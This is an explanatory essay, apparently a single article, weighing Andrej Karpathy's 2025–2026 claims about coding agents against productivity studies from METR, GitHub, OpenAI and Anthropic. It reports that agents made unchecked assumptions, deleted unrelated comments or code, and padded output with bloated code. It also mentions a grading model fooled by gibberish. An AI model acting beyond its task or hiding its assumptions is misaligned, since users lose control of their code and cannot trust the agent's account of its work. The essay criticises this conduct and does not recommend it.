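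Doing more is a gain, but it is easy to overvalue. Suppose a small dashboard would take a programmer 20 hours to build by hand but would be worth only three hours of their time, so they wouldn't build it. If an agent cuts the programmer's share of the work to one hour, building the dashboard leaves them two hours better off. That is a twentyfold speedup, but the benefit is only two hours because the programmer would never have spent the 20.

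Much of what Karpathy wrote concerned the models' mistakes. He saw "subtle conceptual errors" of the kind a hasty junior developer might make, but rarely syntax errors any more. Most often the model made an assumption on his behalf and carried on without checking it. It did not ask about unclear requests, point out contradictions or argue against bad ideas, and it sometimes deleted comments or code unrelated to the task. He advised anyone who cared about their code to watch the models "like a hawk".

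The models also wrote too much code. One would write 1,000 lines of brittle code, then immediately cut them to 100 when Karpathy asked whether it could do something simpler. Anyone who counted lines before he asked would have credited him with ten times the output of a programmer who wrote the short version. To ask, he had to suspect that a shorter version existed, which a beginner might not have done.

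He had tried to stop these habits with a few simple instructions in his CLAUDE.md file, but the habits persisted. That weakens his December explanation of a "skill issue", although a programmer can do more with a memory file than add a few simple instructions.

His most practical advice was to stop telling the agent what to do and to "give it success criteria and watch it go". The agent can write the tests first and then the code that passes them, or use a browser to check whether a web page works. It can also begin with a slow program that is very likely correct. For example, a slow program can find duplicates among 10,000 orders by comparing every order with every other, about 50 million comparisons. The agent then writes a faster program and runs both on thousands of random lists. If the answers differ, the fast program is almost certainly wrong, and the agent can keep working on it without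 a person's help.

This method also uses the agents' stamina, which impressed Karpathy most. He described watching one struggle for 30 minutes with a problem that a person would have put off to another day, and then solve it. But success criteria don't prevent bloated code unless someone thinks to include brevity among them, because 1,000 lines can pass the same tests as 100.

Karpathy thought both the talk of programmers no longer needing an IDE and the excitement about swarms of agents went too far. He kept a few Claude Code sessions on the left of his screen and an IDE on the right, where he read the code and edited it by hand. Cherny, by contrast, had gone a month without opening an IDE, and Yegge ran 20 to 30 agents at once.

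He had also noticed that he was slowly losing his ability to write code by hand. He thought he could still review code well, because writing it requires recalling many small details of syntax that a reader only has to recognise. His impression after about two months is weak evidence, and studies of skill loss are a better guide. But it complicates his December advice to master agents in addition to the older layers of programming, because he was losing some of his skill in one of those layers as he used agents more.

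Finally, he predicted that 2026 would bring a "slopacolypse", a flood of poor AI-generated material on GitHub, in newsletters and scientific preprints, and on social media. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* adds that he expected plenty of "AI hype productivity theater" alongside the real improvements. He didn't say how to measure whether the prediction had come true. One programmer in the Hacker News thread described a small-scale example, in which colleagues pasted a customer's requirements into Claude or Cursor and shipped whatever passed the existing tests. When these colleagues wrote the code themselves, they had tested it more thoroughly and been more willing to support it. The same programmer had heard for two years that the tools were finally good, but agreed only in early 2026, so this account supports both Karpathy's enthusiasm and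 his warning.

### February: one instruction and thirty minutes

By February, eight weeks after listing the parts of a new layer to master, Karpathy had found another one above it. Willison quotes a short essay in which Karpathy described buying a Mac Mini to experiment with "claws", agents that usually run on a person's own computer, take instructions through messaging apps and can act on a schedule. The category takes its name from OpenClaw. Karpathy considered claws a layer on top of agents, just as agents were a layer on top of models. He was wary of running OpenClaw, but liked the look of NanoClaw, whose core engine was only about 4,000 lines, short enough for him to understand in full. The arrival of another layer so soon supports his complaint that the tools kept changing, but it is also a reason not to rush to master each of them.

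On 25 February he posted that programming was becoming unrecognisable. His example was a system to analyse video from his home cameras. He gave an agent the address, username and password of his DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer for running AI models, and one instruction covering the whole job. *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable*, from gu-log, reprints this example with commentary.

The agent had to log in and set up SSH keys, which replace the password at later logins. Then it had to install vLLM, software that runs a model and answers requests from other programs, and use it to run Qwen3-VL, a model that interprets images and video. It had to measure the model's performance, build a service that accepted video, and add a simple web dashboard. After testing everything, it had to register the system with systemd, the part of Linux that starts and supervises background programs, save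 notes for itself, and write Karpathy a report.

The agent worked for about 30 minutes. It ran into several problems, looked up solutions online, fixed the faults and came back with the report. Karpathy did nothing in the meantime. He wrote that three months earlier the job would have taken a weekend.

If a weekend project means ten hours of work, the agent finished in a twentieth of the time and needed only a few minutes of Karpathy's time. This is a good example of the laser beam he had described to Cherny, but the job suits an agent unusually well. The components are popular and well documented, anyone can see whether each one runs, there is no old code to preserve, and a broken dashboard inconveniences only Karpathy. It is also easier to justify giving an agent the password to a home computer than to a company's server.

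Karpathy's own knowledge also contributed to the result. His one-sentence instruction named the serving software, the model and the service manager, and put the steps in a workable order. Someone who had never heard of vLLM or systemd could have asked for "a system to watch my cameras", but the agent would then have had to make many more choices, and the January notes describe what happens when a model makes choices without asking. Karpathy made the same point in a reply, writing, "It's not magic, it's delegation." He told another reader that deep technical expertise might multiply a programmer's results even more than before.

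In the most quoted line of the February post, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He qualified this with "a number of asterisks", noting that the agents still needed direction, judgement, taste and hints, and did best on well-specified tasks whose results they could test. The line still exaggerates the change, because in his review of 2025, written before the Christmas holiday, he had already called Claude Code the first convincing agent and described apps he had vibe coded earlier in the year.

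He called the skilled end of this work "agentic engineering" and thought that doing it at the highest level gave programmers very high leverage. They would start several agents, give them tasks in English and review the results in parallel. He thought the greatest gains would come from setting up a long-running claw with the right tools, memory and instructions to manage those agents. He also applied a saying from Tesla, "Every action is error", to software. Whenever an agent has to stop and wait for a person, the programmer should look for a way to prevent the next interruption.

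A month earlier he had called the excitement about swarms premature and recommended watching the models like a hawk. He may have changed his mind, or may have been describing a goal rather than his daily routine. The two pieces of advice can also apply to different code, since a payment system needs closer supervision than a camera dashboard. But a programmer deciding what to practise would have got two rather different answers within 30 days.

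His account of how much code he typed himself also changed. The blog hoctroviet summarises an interview in which he described living in a "perpetual state of AI psychosis" and estimated that he had not typed a single line of code since December. In late January, however, he said he was still using an IDE for manual edits. Both statements can't be literally true, and the January one is probably more accurate because he made it closer to the time.

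### March: autoresearch

Autoresearch applied the advice about success criteria to Karpathy's own field. The task was to find better ways to train nanochat, the small imitation of ChatGPT on which agents had been of so little use to him in October. Progress on nanochat was easy to express as a number. On 31 January he reported that it could beat the benchmark score of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, after 3.04 hours of training at a cost of about $73. OpenAI had needed 168 hours and about $43,000. Many of the latest improvements had come from another open project, modded-nanogpt. Autoresearch handed the search for further improvements to an agent, which repeats four steps:

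1. It reads the training code and the earlier results, and thinks of a change that might help.
2. It edits the code.
3. It runs a short experiment and records the score.
4. If the score has improved, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

The agent replaces the training code with a new version whenever the new version produces a model with lower error. Computer scientists call this hill climbing, and it is one of the oldest search methods, but having a language model propose the changes is new. Older programs for tuning neural networks typically adjust numbers that a person has marked as adjustable, such as the size of each training step, whereas a coding agent can rewrite any part of the training code and use what it has learned from other people's code.

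Willison describes Karpathy's system as running hundreds of such experiments "semi-autonomously". He gives fuller results for a variant that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used to speed up Liquid. Liquid is the company's 20-year-old template software, which fills gaps in a page with details such as the customer's name. Lütke gave an agent a file of instructions and a script that ran the tests and a speed benchmark. In about two days, around 120 experiments produced 93 commits. Together, the commits made Liquid 53% faster on the benchmark and cut by 61% the number of times it set aside memory.

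Each change was small. In one, the agent replaced a general text-searching routine with a simpler one that looks for a single byte, which cut the time needed to read a template by about 12%. In another, it prepared the text for every whole number from 0 to 999 in advance, which avoided 267 memory allocations each time the software produced a page. Hundreds of people had already worked on Liquid, so these improvements were not easy to find, but few people would patiently test 120 such ideas. Willison also stresses that Liquid had 974 unit tests, which could catch a change that made the software faster by breaking it.

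The 53% figure describes the software's speed, not how fast Lütke worked. Nobody timed him doing the same work by hand, which he might never have found time to do. Willison takes the case as evidence that agents let people who are constantly interrupted write serious code again, which is closer to Karpathy's "doing more" than to a tenfold speedup.

Hill climbing has several weaknesses. The agent discards any change that makes the score worse at first, even if it would have led to a larger gain later. A change that helps in a short training run may do nothing in a long one. Scores also vary by chance. If they typically vary by 1% and none of 120 changes has any effect, the luckiest change will still look about 2.5% better. Chance can't explain a 53% gain, but improvements in training are often small, so the agent or a person needs to repeat the promising runs. The method also requires a goal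 that a script can score, and somebody has to choose that goal.

By late 2026, AI companies were giving agents larger parts of their research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But in November it reported that its agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that delegate hours of work to other agents, but notes that no AI system can yet design and build its own successor.

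### April: the Sequoia talk

On 20 April Karpathy spoke in San Francisco at *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), an event that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital holds for founders and researchers. Karpathy (2026) explains in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* that a model wrote both the summary and the tidied transcript he posted afterwards, so other people's transcripts are a better guide to his words, though they also contain slips. In his example about installing software by giving instructions to an agent, the product's name appears as OpenClaw in *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026) and as Claude Code in hoctroviet's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026).

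The interviewer, Stephanie Zhan of Sequoia, began with his remark about feeling behind and asked whether the feeling had been exhilarating or unsettling. He said it was both and traced the feeling to December, four months earlier, when he was on a break and had more time than usual. The pieces of code from the latest models "just came out fine", he asked for larger pieces, and eventually he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected one. He had since filled a folder with side projects, but he did not say whether he had caught up.

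The holiday plays a larger role in his later account than in the December post. A programmer with the same model but a normal working week could have experienced a much less dramatic change that December.

#### Why some work goes first

Karpathy explained the models' uneven abilities by saying that they most easily automate tasks people can verify, whereas traditional programs automate tasks people can specify. In a November 2025 post that Willison quotes, he had written that for a model to practise a task, the task must be resettable, so that the model can start again from the same position, and efficient, so that it can make many attempts. An automatic process must also be able to score each attempt.

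Fixing a bug meets all three conditions, but negotiating a contract meets none of them very well, because nobody can repeat the same meeting, each attempt takes days, and the parties may argue for years about whether the result was good.

By April he had added a second factor, whether the AI companies care. In a post earlier that month he pointed out that coding is also worth a great deal to business customers, so the largest part of each company's team works on improving it. At Sequoia he used chess as an example. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, which people took for a sign of general progress, but Karpathy understood that OpenAI had put a large amount of chess into the training data.

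The two factors help explain why one model can reorganise a 100,000-line program and still advise a person to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car needs to be there. They also explain why people disagree about AI. In the April post he contrasted the free voice version of ChatGPT, which fails at silly questions in Instagram videos, with the most expensive version of Codex, which can restructure a whole codebase in an hour. Someone who has used only the free voice version will find reports about that version of Codex hard to believe.

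The "verifiable plus labs care" theory is hard to prove wrong, though, because people can infer what the labs cared about from what the models do well. To test it, somebody would have to find out what the labs train on and then predict which abilities will lag. In a 30 April post of highlights from the talk, Karpathy (2026) wrote that he was "still not 100% satisfied" with the explanation. He also told the audience that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, and suggested a council of models to judge writing. But a council whose members share a blind spot could make the same mistake as the grading model that gave full marks to "dhdhdhdh".

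#### What the agents still got wrong

Two of his examples suggest that the December change was narrower than the February post implied. While working on microGPT, which reduces the training of a language model to the simplest possible program, he kept asking a model to simplify the code further, and it couldn't. He compared the experience to pulling teeth. Agents had failed him on nanochat in October for much the same reason, as the code was unusual and had to be very tidy. He was still reporting the old problem on this sort of work after several new models had come out. He also said that code from agents sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack", because it worked but was bloated, repetitive and fragile. Both complaints fit his theory, since it is much easier to test whether a program works than whether it is elegant.

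His other example was a fault in MenuGen, his restaurant-menu app. Customers sign in with a Google account and buy credits through the payment company Stripe. The agent wrote code that matched payments to accounts by email address. If a customer signs in with a work address and pays with a personal one, the app takes the money but never adds the credits to their account. The solution is to give every customer a permanent ID number and attach it to the payment.

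A test could easily miss this fault, because a developer who tries the app will probably use the same address twice. That makes it a good example of the assumptions Karpathy complained about in January. Finding it requires thinking about how people use email more than knowing syntax.

He made a similar distinction between what to delegate and what to know. He no longer remembers whether a given library calls an option `dim` or `axis`, and leaves such details to the agent, which has excellent recall. But he still needs to know how a tensor, the grid of numbers that neural networks work on, is stored in memory. Some operations only change how the program reads the stored numbers, while others copy them all. A programmer who doesn't know the difference may accept code that gives the right answer but wastes memory.

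#### Whether understanding can be delegated

Karpathy ended the talk with a line from someone else's post that he kept thinking about: "You can outsource your thinking but you can't outsource your understanding." He felt he was becoming the bottleneck because he couldn't direct agents until he knew what he was trying to build and why it was worth doing. He therefore valued tools that helped him learn. He had models turn the articles he read into a personal wiki, then asked questions of the wiki.

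Earlier in the talk Karpathy had said that everything is ultimately automatable, which seems to leave no permanent place for human understanding. The two statements are consistent only if they are about different things. No one can have someone else understand a subject for them, just as no one can have someone else exercise for them. But whether software will always need a person who understands it depends on future models. Karpathy thinks it does now because models "don't excel at understanding". Zhan closed by wondering whether he would be fully automated out of the loop in a couple of years.

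In July Willison (2026) reported on a talk by Geoffrey Litt, who advised programmers to "understand to participate". Litt worried that as agents make ever larger changes, programmers' understanding of the code gradually falls out of date. They can still approve the agent's suggestions but have fewer ideas of their own about what to do next. The same concern applies to Karpathy's hope of removing himself as the bottleneck, because each interruption he eliminates saves time but also removes a chance to learn what the program does.

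#### From ten times to "a lot more than 10x"

At Sequoia, Karpathy distinguished between his two best-known terms, vibe coding and agentic engineering. He said vibe coding now lets anyone make some software, while agentic engineering means using agents to work faster without lowering professional standards of quality, so the programmer is still responsible for every security hole. To hire agentic engineers, he would ask candidates to build a secure Twitter clone, then have ten Codex agents try to break into it.

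He then returned to the 10x figure from his December post. People used to talk about the 10x engineer, he said, but those who are very good at agentic engineering "peak a lot more than 10x". This claim is stronger than the December one but looser, because it shifts from comparing programmers with each other to the speedup one programmer gains from the tools, and "peak" suggests a best performance rather than an average. He was giving his impression, and he named no person, project or measurement. He also didn't say that he had become ten times more powerful himself. When Zhan asked what distinguishes an expert from a mediocre user, he answered that experts use all the features of their tools and invest in their setup. This repeats his December advice, and he gave no evidence that it accounts for the difference.

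The first theme in the highlights he posted was that models do much more than speed up existing work. His main example was his app MenuGen. After building it, he saw somebody give Google's Gemini a photo of a menu and ask it to put pictures of the dishes directly on the menu, which it did. He concluded that his app shouldn't exist. Building MenuGen ten times faster would still have meant spending time on a program nobody needed.

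### From May: at Anthropic

Karpathy joined Anthropic on 19 May to work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. DoNews reported that he gave research and development at the frontier of language models as his reason. He had written the December post nearly five months earlier without naming any company's product as the best, and in January he credited Codex as well as Claude for the December change. His new job was also not to sell Claude Code, so the move doesn't show that the post was an advertisement. It does suggest that he took the models' progress seriously, though he could still be wrong about how much faster it makes programmers.

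On 9 June Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy on Claude Fable 5, a new model from the company that now employed him. Karpathy wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap" and that his demand for it was growing substantially. He listed dashboards, explanations, single-use apps, and a version of an experiment-tracking program built for just one project. He used "10X" again, this time for making a test suite ten times as large.

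He explained his growing demand with the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. If agents cut the time per program to a tenth and a programmer then wants 15 times as many programs, the programmer will spend one and a half times as long on them. The programmer would produce far more programs but also be busier, which may be part of why Karpathy could get so much done and still feel behind. But the fifteenth program is usually less useful than the first, so the benefit grows by less than the number of programs.

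Outsiders also had less of his work to examine. In late June, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted in *大神Karpathy用Claude的方式，原来是这样的？* (2026) that his open-source activity had dropped sharply since he joined Anthropic and that he was posting less on X. Outsiders can't examine research inside a company the way they could read nanochat and judge how it had changed.

The article also reprints a CLAUDE.md file that was circulating as the one Karpathy used. Its only known source was someone who claimed that a friend had obtained it. The file tells the model to read existing code before writing, state its assumptions, make the smallest possible change and write a failing test before fixing a bug. These sensible rules match his January complaints almost point by point, but anyone who had read the complaints could have written them. In January he had written that the models kept making these mistakes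 even after he tried a few simple instructions of his own.

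## How large the gain from coding agents has been measured to be

Karpathy published no measurements of his own speedup, so testing the tenfold figure requires studies of other people. Some researchers time people on a task with and without AI. Others count what each person produces, such as pull requests or releases. Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. Projects that nobody would have started without an agent are the hardest to measure.

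"More powerful" could mean faster work, more output or new projects, but the share of code written by AI is little evidence of any of these. A programmer who used to type 100 lines a day, and now types 10 while an agent writes 90, still produces 100 lines. For the same reason, we can't tell how much more Cherny got done from the fact that Claude wrote every line of his code for a month. Karpathy said in January that he mainly did more, rather than the same work faster, which suggests more output and new projects, but his camera dashboard example was about how long the work took.

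### What a tenfold gain would require

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speedup as 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) when a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast. If coding is 30% of the job and becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes about 1.4 times as fast. If coding is 80% of the job, the same speedup makes the whole job about 3.6 times as fast.

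The right value of *p*, the share of the job that agents can speed up, is uncertain. Software.com, which monitored 250,000 developers, found that the median one codes for 52 minutes a day, or about 11% of a 40-hour week. At that share, even instantaneous coding would make the whole job only 1.12 times as fast. But agents also read code, track down bugs and run tests, so they can speed up much more of the job than the typing.

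A tenfold gain means doing in four hours what used to take a 40-hour week. Those four hours have to cover both the work the agent doesn't speed up and the time the coding still takes. If the agent speeds up 95% of the job, it must make that part 19 times as fast. If it speeds up 99%, 11 times is enough. If it speeds up 90% or less, the rest of the job takes at least four hours by itself, so no finite speedup can produce a tenfold gain.

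The formula also leaves out the work that agents create. Suppose again that coding was 80% of the job and becomes ten times as fast, but checking the agent's code takes time equal to 10% of the old week. The overall speedup falls from 3.6 times to 2.6 times.

Early trials of GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, found a much larger speedup in a short exercise than on the job. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026), a review of the research, cites an experiment in which programmers with Copilot took 55.8% less time to write a small web server, making them about 2.3 times as fast. In field experiments, people with Copilot produced 13 to 22% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 8 to 9% more at Accenture. If Copilot had sped up all coding as much as it sped up the exercise, the Microsoft figures would mean that it helped with only 20 to 32% of the work. It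 probably also helped less with real code than with a small, standard program.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR published the best-known trial in July 2025. Fortune reports that its researchers recruited 16 experienced software developers to work on 246 real tasks from their own open-source projects. The researchers randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. If developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI mostly where they expected it to help, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of the tool from the ease of the task.

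Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. According to The Next Web, they lost time finding and fixing the AI's errors, steering it and waiting for it to finish.

The trial ran from February to June 2025, so it didn't measure the effect of Opus 4.5 or the GPT-5.1 models. It also tested AI on projects the developers knew well, where people are hardest to beat. Karpathy knew nanochat well too, and in October 2025 he also found agents unhelpful on it. The trial's lasting contribution is evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool is saving them time.

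In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by an estimated 4% for the new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These estimates are equivalent to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. Part of the data predates the November models.

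METR calls these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they were leaving out some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One person didn't complete any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

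The missing tasks matter a great deal for Karpathy's claim. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, a tenfold difference. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, including one such 20-hour job. If the agent cuts that job to two hours and shortens everything else by 4%, the total falls to about 79 hours, and the developer is 1.27 times as fast. If the developer withholds the 20-hour job, the experiment measures only the 4% reduction in the other work.

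So tenfold gains on single tasks probably occur, and METR's experiment was unlikely to record them. But in this example the hidden job raises the overall gain only from 1.04 to 1.27. Jobs of that kind would have to fill nearly all of a developer's time before the overall gain approached ten.

METR also had trouble measuring task times, because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. If an agent runs for an hour and needs ten minutes of attention, the task took an hour of elapsed time but ten minutes of the developer's time. The developer's time is more relevant for someone who directs several agents at once, but developers can't easily keep track of it.

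In May METR published a survey instead of another trial. In a METR chart reproduced by vibecodehq.pages.dev, technical workers say AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable in early 2026. These are estimates of value rather than speed, so they can include work that people would not otherwise have done. They cover roughly the tools Karpathy had in mind, a few months after his post. People's own estimates were too high in 2025, and even these are far below a tenfold gain.

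### More code, few more releases

In the largest study of 2026, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a gain of more than tenfold, but only in lines of code. They examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share their projects, by combining public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's internal data on who had started using which tool.

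They compared each new user of a tool with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because by 2025 a developer with no visible trace of AI might still have been using it privately, which would have made the tools look less effective than they were. They also ran the comparison on adopters of two products that don't use AI, and found very small effects. This makes it less likely that the gains come merely from people taking up new tools when they are about to be busy.

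The table gives their estimates for a developer who has adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone on a remote computer until they finish. A release is a numbered version of a program, packaged for people to use.

| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
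| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The figures are the sum of the separate effects of the three kinds of tool. Autocomplete raised commits by 36%, agents working alongside the programmer by 109%, and remote agents by 34%. Compared with autocomplete alone, which is closer to Karpathy's baseline, the agents roughly doubled commits and raised releases by about 18%.

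Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop from code to releases to the human work that remains at each stage. Someone has to review each pull request before it becomes part of the program, and someone has to decide when a version is ready to release. They estimate the "elasticity of substitution" between AI output and this human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, more of one would be useless without more of the other, and higher values mean that substitution is easier.

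In a simplified version of their model, with equal weight on code and human effort, multiplying the code by *k* while human effort stays the same multiplies the finished output by

(½*k*^−3 + ½)^(−1/3)

Ten times as much code raises output by a factor of 1.26, and unlimited code raises it by about the same factor, because the human stage is by then the only constraint. Output would rise further only if the human stage changed, for example if agents produced code that people could review faster.

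The gain also varies widely between people. Agents working alongside the programmer raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter. The study averages individual percentages, so a casual user counts as much as a professional. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. The gain for full-time programmers is therefore likely to be smaller than the headline figure.

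One result that bears on Karpathy's "skill issue" comes from people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. After an early burst, the gain in their commits fell and then levelled off for months, even though they kept getting more practice. It rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. If they had mainly lacked practice, the gain should have climbed gradually. Practice may still have helped them use the new model, but the rise required the new model.

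Because a GitHub release may not be useful software, Demirer and colleagues also looked at new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications had grown since mid-2025, quickly on Apple's and Chrome's stores and very little on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months had not grown on any of the four, and more of them failed to reach even a modest audience. Either many of them were poor, or people had not yet found the good ones.

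This is fairly strong evidence that agents had not yet multiplied the amount of software that people use, but it leaves out some of what Karpathy valued. His camera dashboard would never appear in an app store, and it would be useful even with one user. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves. Most of its data come from 2025, so it covers only the first weeks of Opus 4.5.

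### What people asked of Codex

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses how individuals, outside organisations and OpenAI's own staff used OpenAI's Codex in the first half of 2026. It does not measure how much they gained from using it. OpenAI employed or paid several of the researchers.

In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request for work that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated these times from the text of the requests, and the estimates do not show whether Codex finished the work.

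Text output grew even faster. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. These increases don't measure how much more work people did, because people were moving from chatbots to agents, which write far more text for the same job as they read files, run commands and try again.

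Johnston and colleagues also counted how many agents people ran at once, which may be the most useful number for judging the tenfold claim. Someone running five agents can get much more done in the same hours than someone who waits for one. In one week of June, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at the same time. At OpenAI only 11% never did, and 29% had five or more running at once at some point. On a typical day, agents ran for 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee and about 71 hours for the heaviest 1%. These employees had cheap access, training and colleagues to learn from, so outsiders may have been using far less than the tools allowed. That supports Karpathy's idea of unused capacity, but it doesn't show how much useful work the capacity would yield.

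Companies that treated AI use as a goal in itself got poor results. Amazon ranked employees by AI use on an internal leaderboard called Kirorank. According to vibecodehq.pages.dev, some employees ran agents excessively to climb the ranking, which raised costs without producing more work, and Amazon shut the leaderboard down. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, and its chief operating officer said the spending had not led to a measurable increase in completed projects.

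### Anthropic's research

People at the companies that make coding agents should be the most likely to get a tenfold gain. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

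METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses an index of benchmark performance to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, rather than studying individual engineers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

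METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also involves tasks with clear answers.

Models can improve twice as fast even if researchers have become more than twice as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

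(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same amount of computing power, ten times as much research labour would make progress only about 3.5 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the increase in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, its effect equalled multiplying research labour by about 2.7. Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI too much credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power, and allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. A share of exactly half would mean that AI had the same effect as roughly doubling research labour.

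The exponents are assumptions, so these figures are rough, but they suggest a gain of two or three times among people who were probably among the best in the world at using agents. A gain of that size can still have enormous consequences that an individual's tenfold gain on small projects would not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that improve themselves without human help less than a year away.

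### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. But an agent-workday is eight hours of a program running, which may produce a finished experiment or a long series of failed attempts.

Over the previous six months, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The agents did very little high-level planning. But they saved time in ways that the amount of code written does not reflect. They were good at troubleshooting OpenAI's research systems, and several teams that had held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall, with one team ending its sessions. By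 Amdahl's law, shorter waits for colleagues can save more time than faster typing, because they shorten a part of the job that earlier coding tools did not speed up.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the share of delegated research tasks agents completed without help, among those that would take a person two to four hours, rose from an estimated 23% in March to 46% by October. Success also varied greatly by type of task. In Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the work of writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

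Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and that describing it to an agent and checking the result takes ten minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 46%, the average task then takes 107 minutes, so the researcher is about 1.7 times as fast. At 79% the researcher is about 3.8 times as fast, and at 25% only 1.2 times. The agent would have to succeed about 96% of the time for a tenfold gain. This calculation understates the gain a little by treating failed attempts as worthless, since they often contain something useful and one correction may rescue them. But it also assumes, optimistically, that ten minutes is enough to tell a good result from a bad one.

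The charts in the November report show the same gap between code and results as the GitHub study. Grendel1209 (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads them as showing that lines of code per contributor rose about eightfold while experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Grendel1209 doubts that the eightfold rise measures productivity, and argues that OpenAI's figures should make people less confident in METR's conclusions about Anthropic.

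That argument is partly persuasive, because the two companies had similar models and should have seen similar gains. But experiments use scarce computing power, so the number of experiments might not rise even if researchers became much better at choosing and preparing them. OpenAI had warned in September that the tasks agents are worst at would take up more of people's effort and become the bottleneck.

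Heavy use is also expensive. In August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen reports that top users reached $23,000 a day by November. A freelance programmer could not afford that much use, even if it brought a tenfold gain.

### Quality and the time it takes to check

There is less evidence on the quality of agents' code than on its quantity. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' changes on SWE-bench Verified with the changes the projects' developers had made to fix the same problems. The agents' changes were consistently longer, even when the agents had high success rates. Karpathy had made the same complaint in January. Extra lines make an agent look more productive when output is measured by the amount of code, but they make its user less productive because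 they take longer to review.

Tests do not remove the need for this review. Wang and colleagues point out that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an agent, and usually let it generate the tests along with the code. Somebody then has to check that the tests match what the program was supposed to do. Wang and colleagues also cite a survey in which less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing agents' code. If those developers overlook more faults, some of the work they seem to save is only postponed, and possibly passed on to a colleague.

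Bhati cites researchers who argue that AI-assisted programming can make experienced developers less productive by leaving them with more code to maintain. None of the trials so far lasted long enough to settle this. An experiment that measures only the time taken to finish a task leaves out a repair made six months later. But by then a better agent may be able to make the repair easily, so it is hard to predict the eventual maintenance work from how people maintain code today.

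### Why the figures disagree

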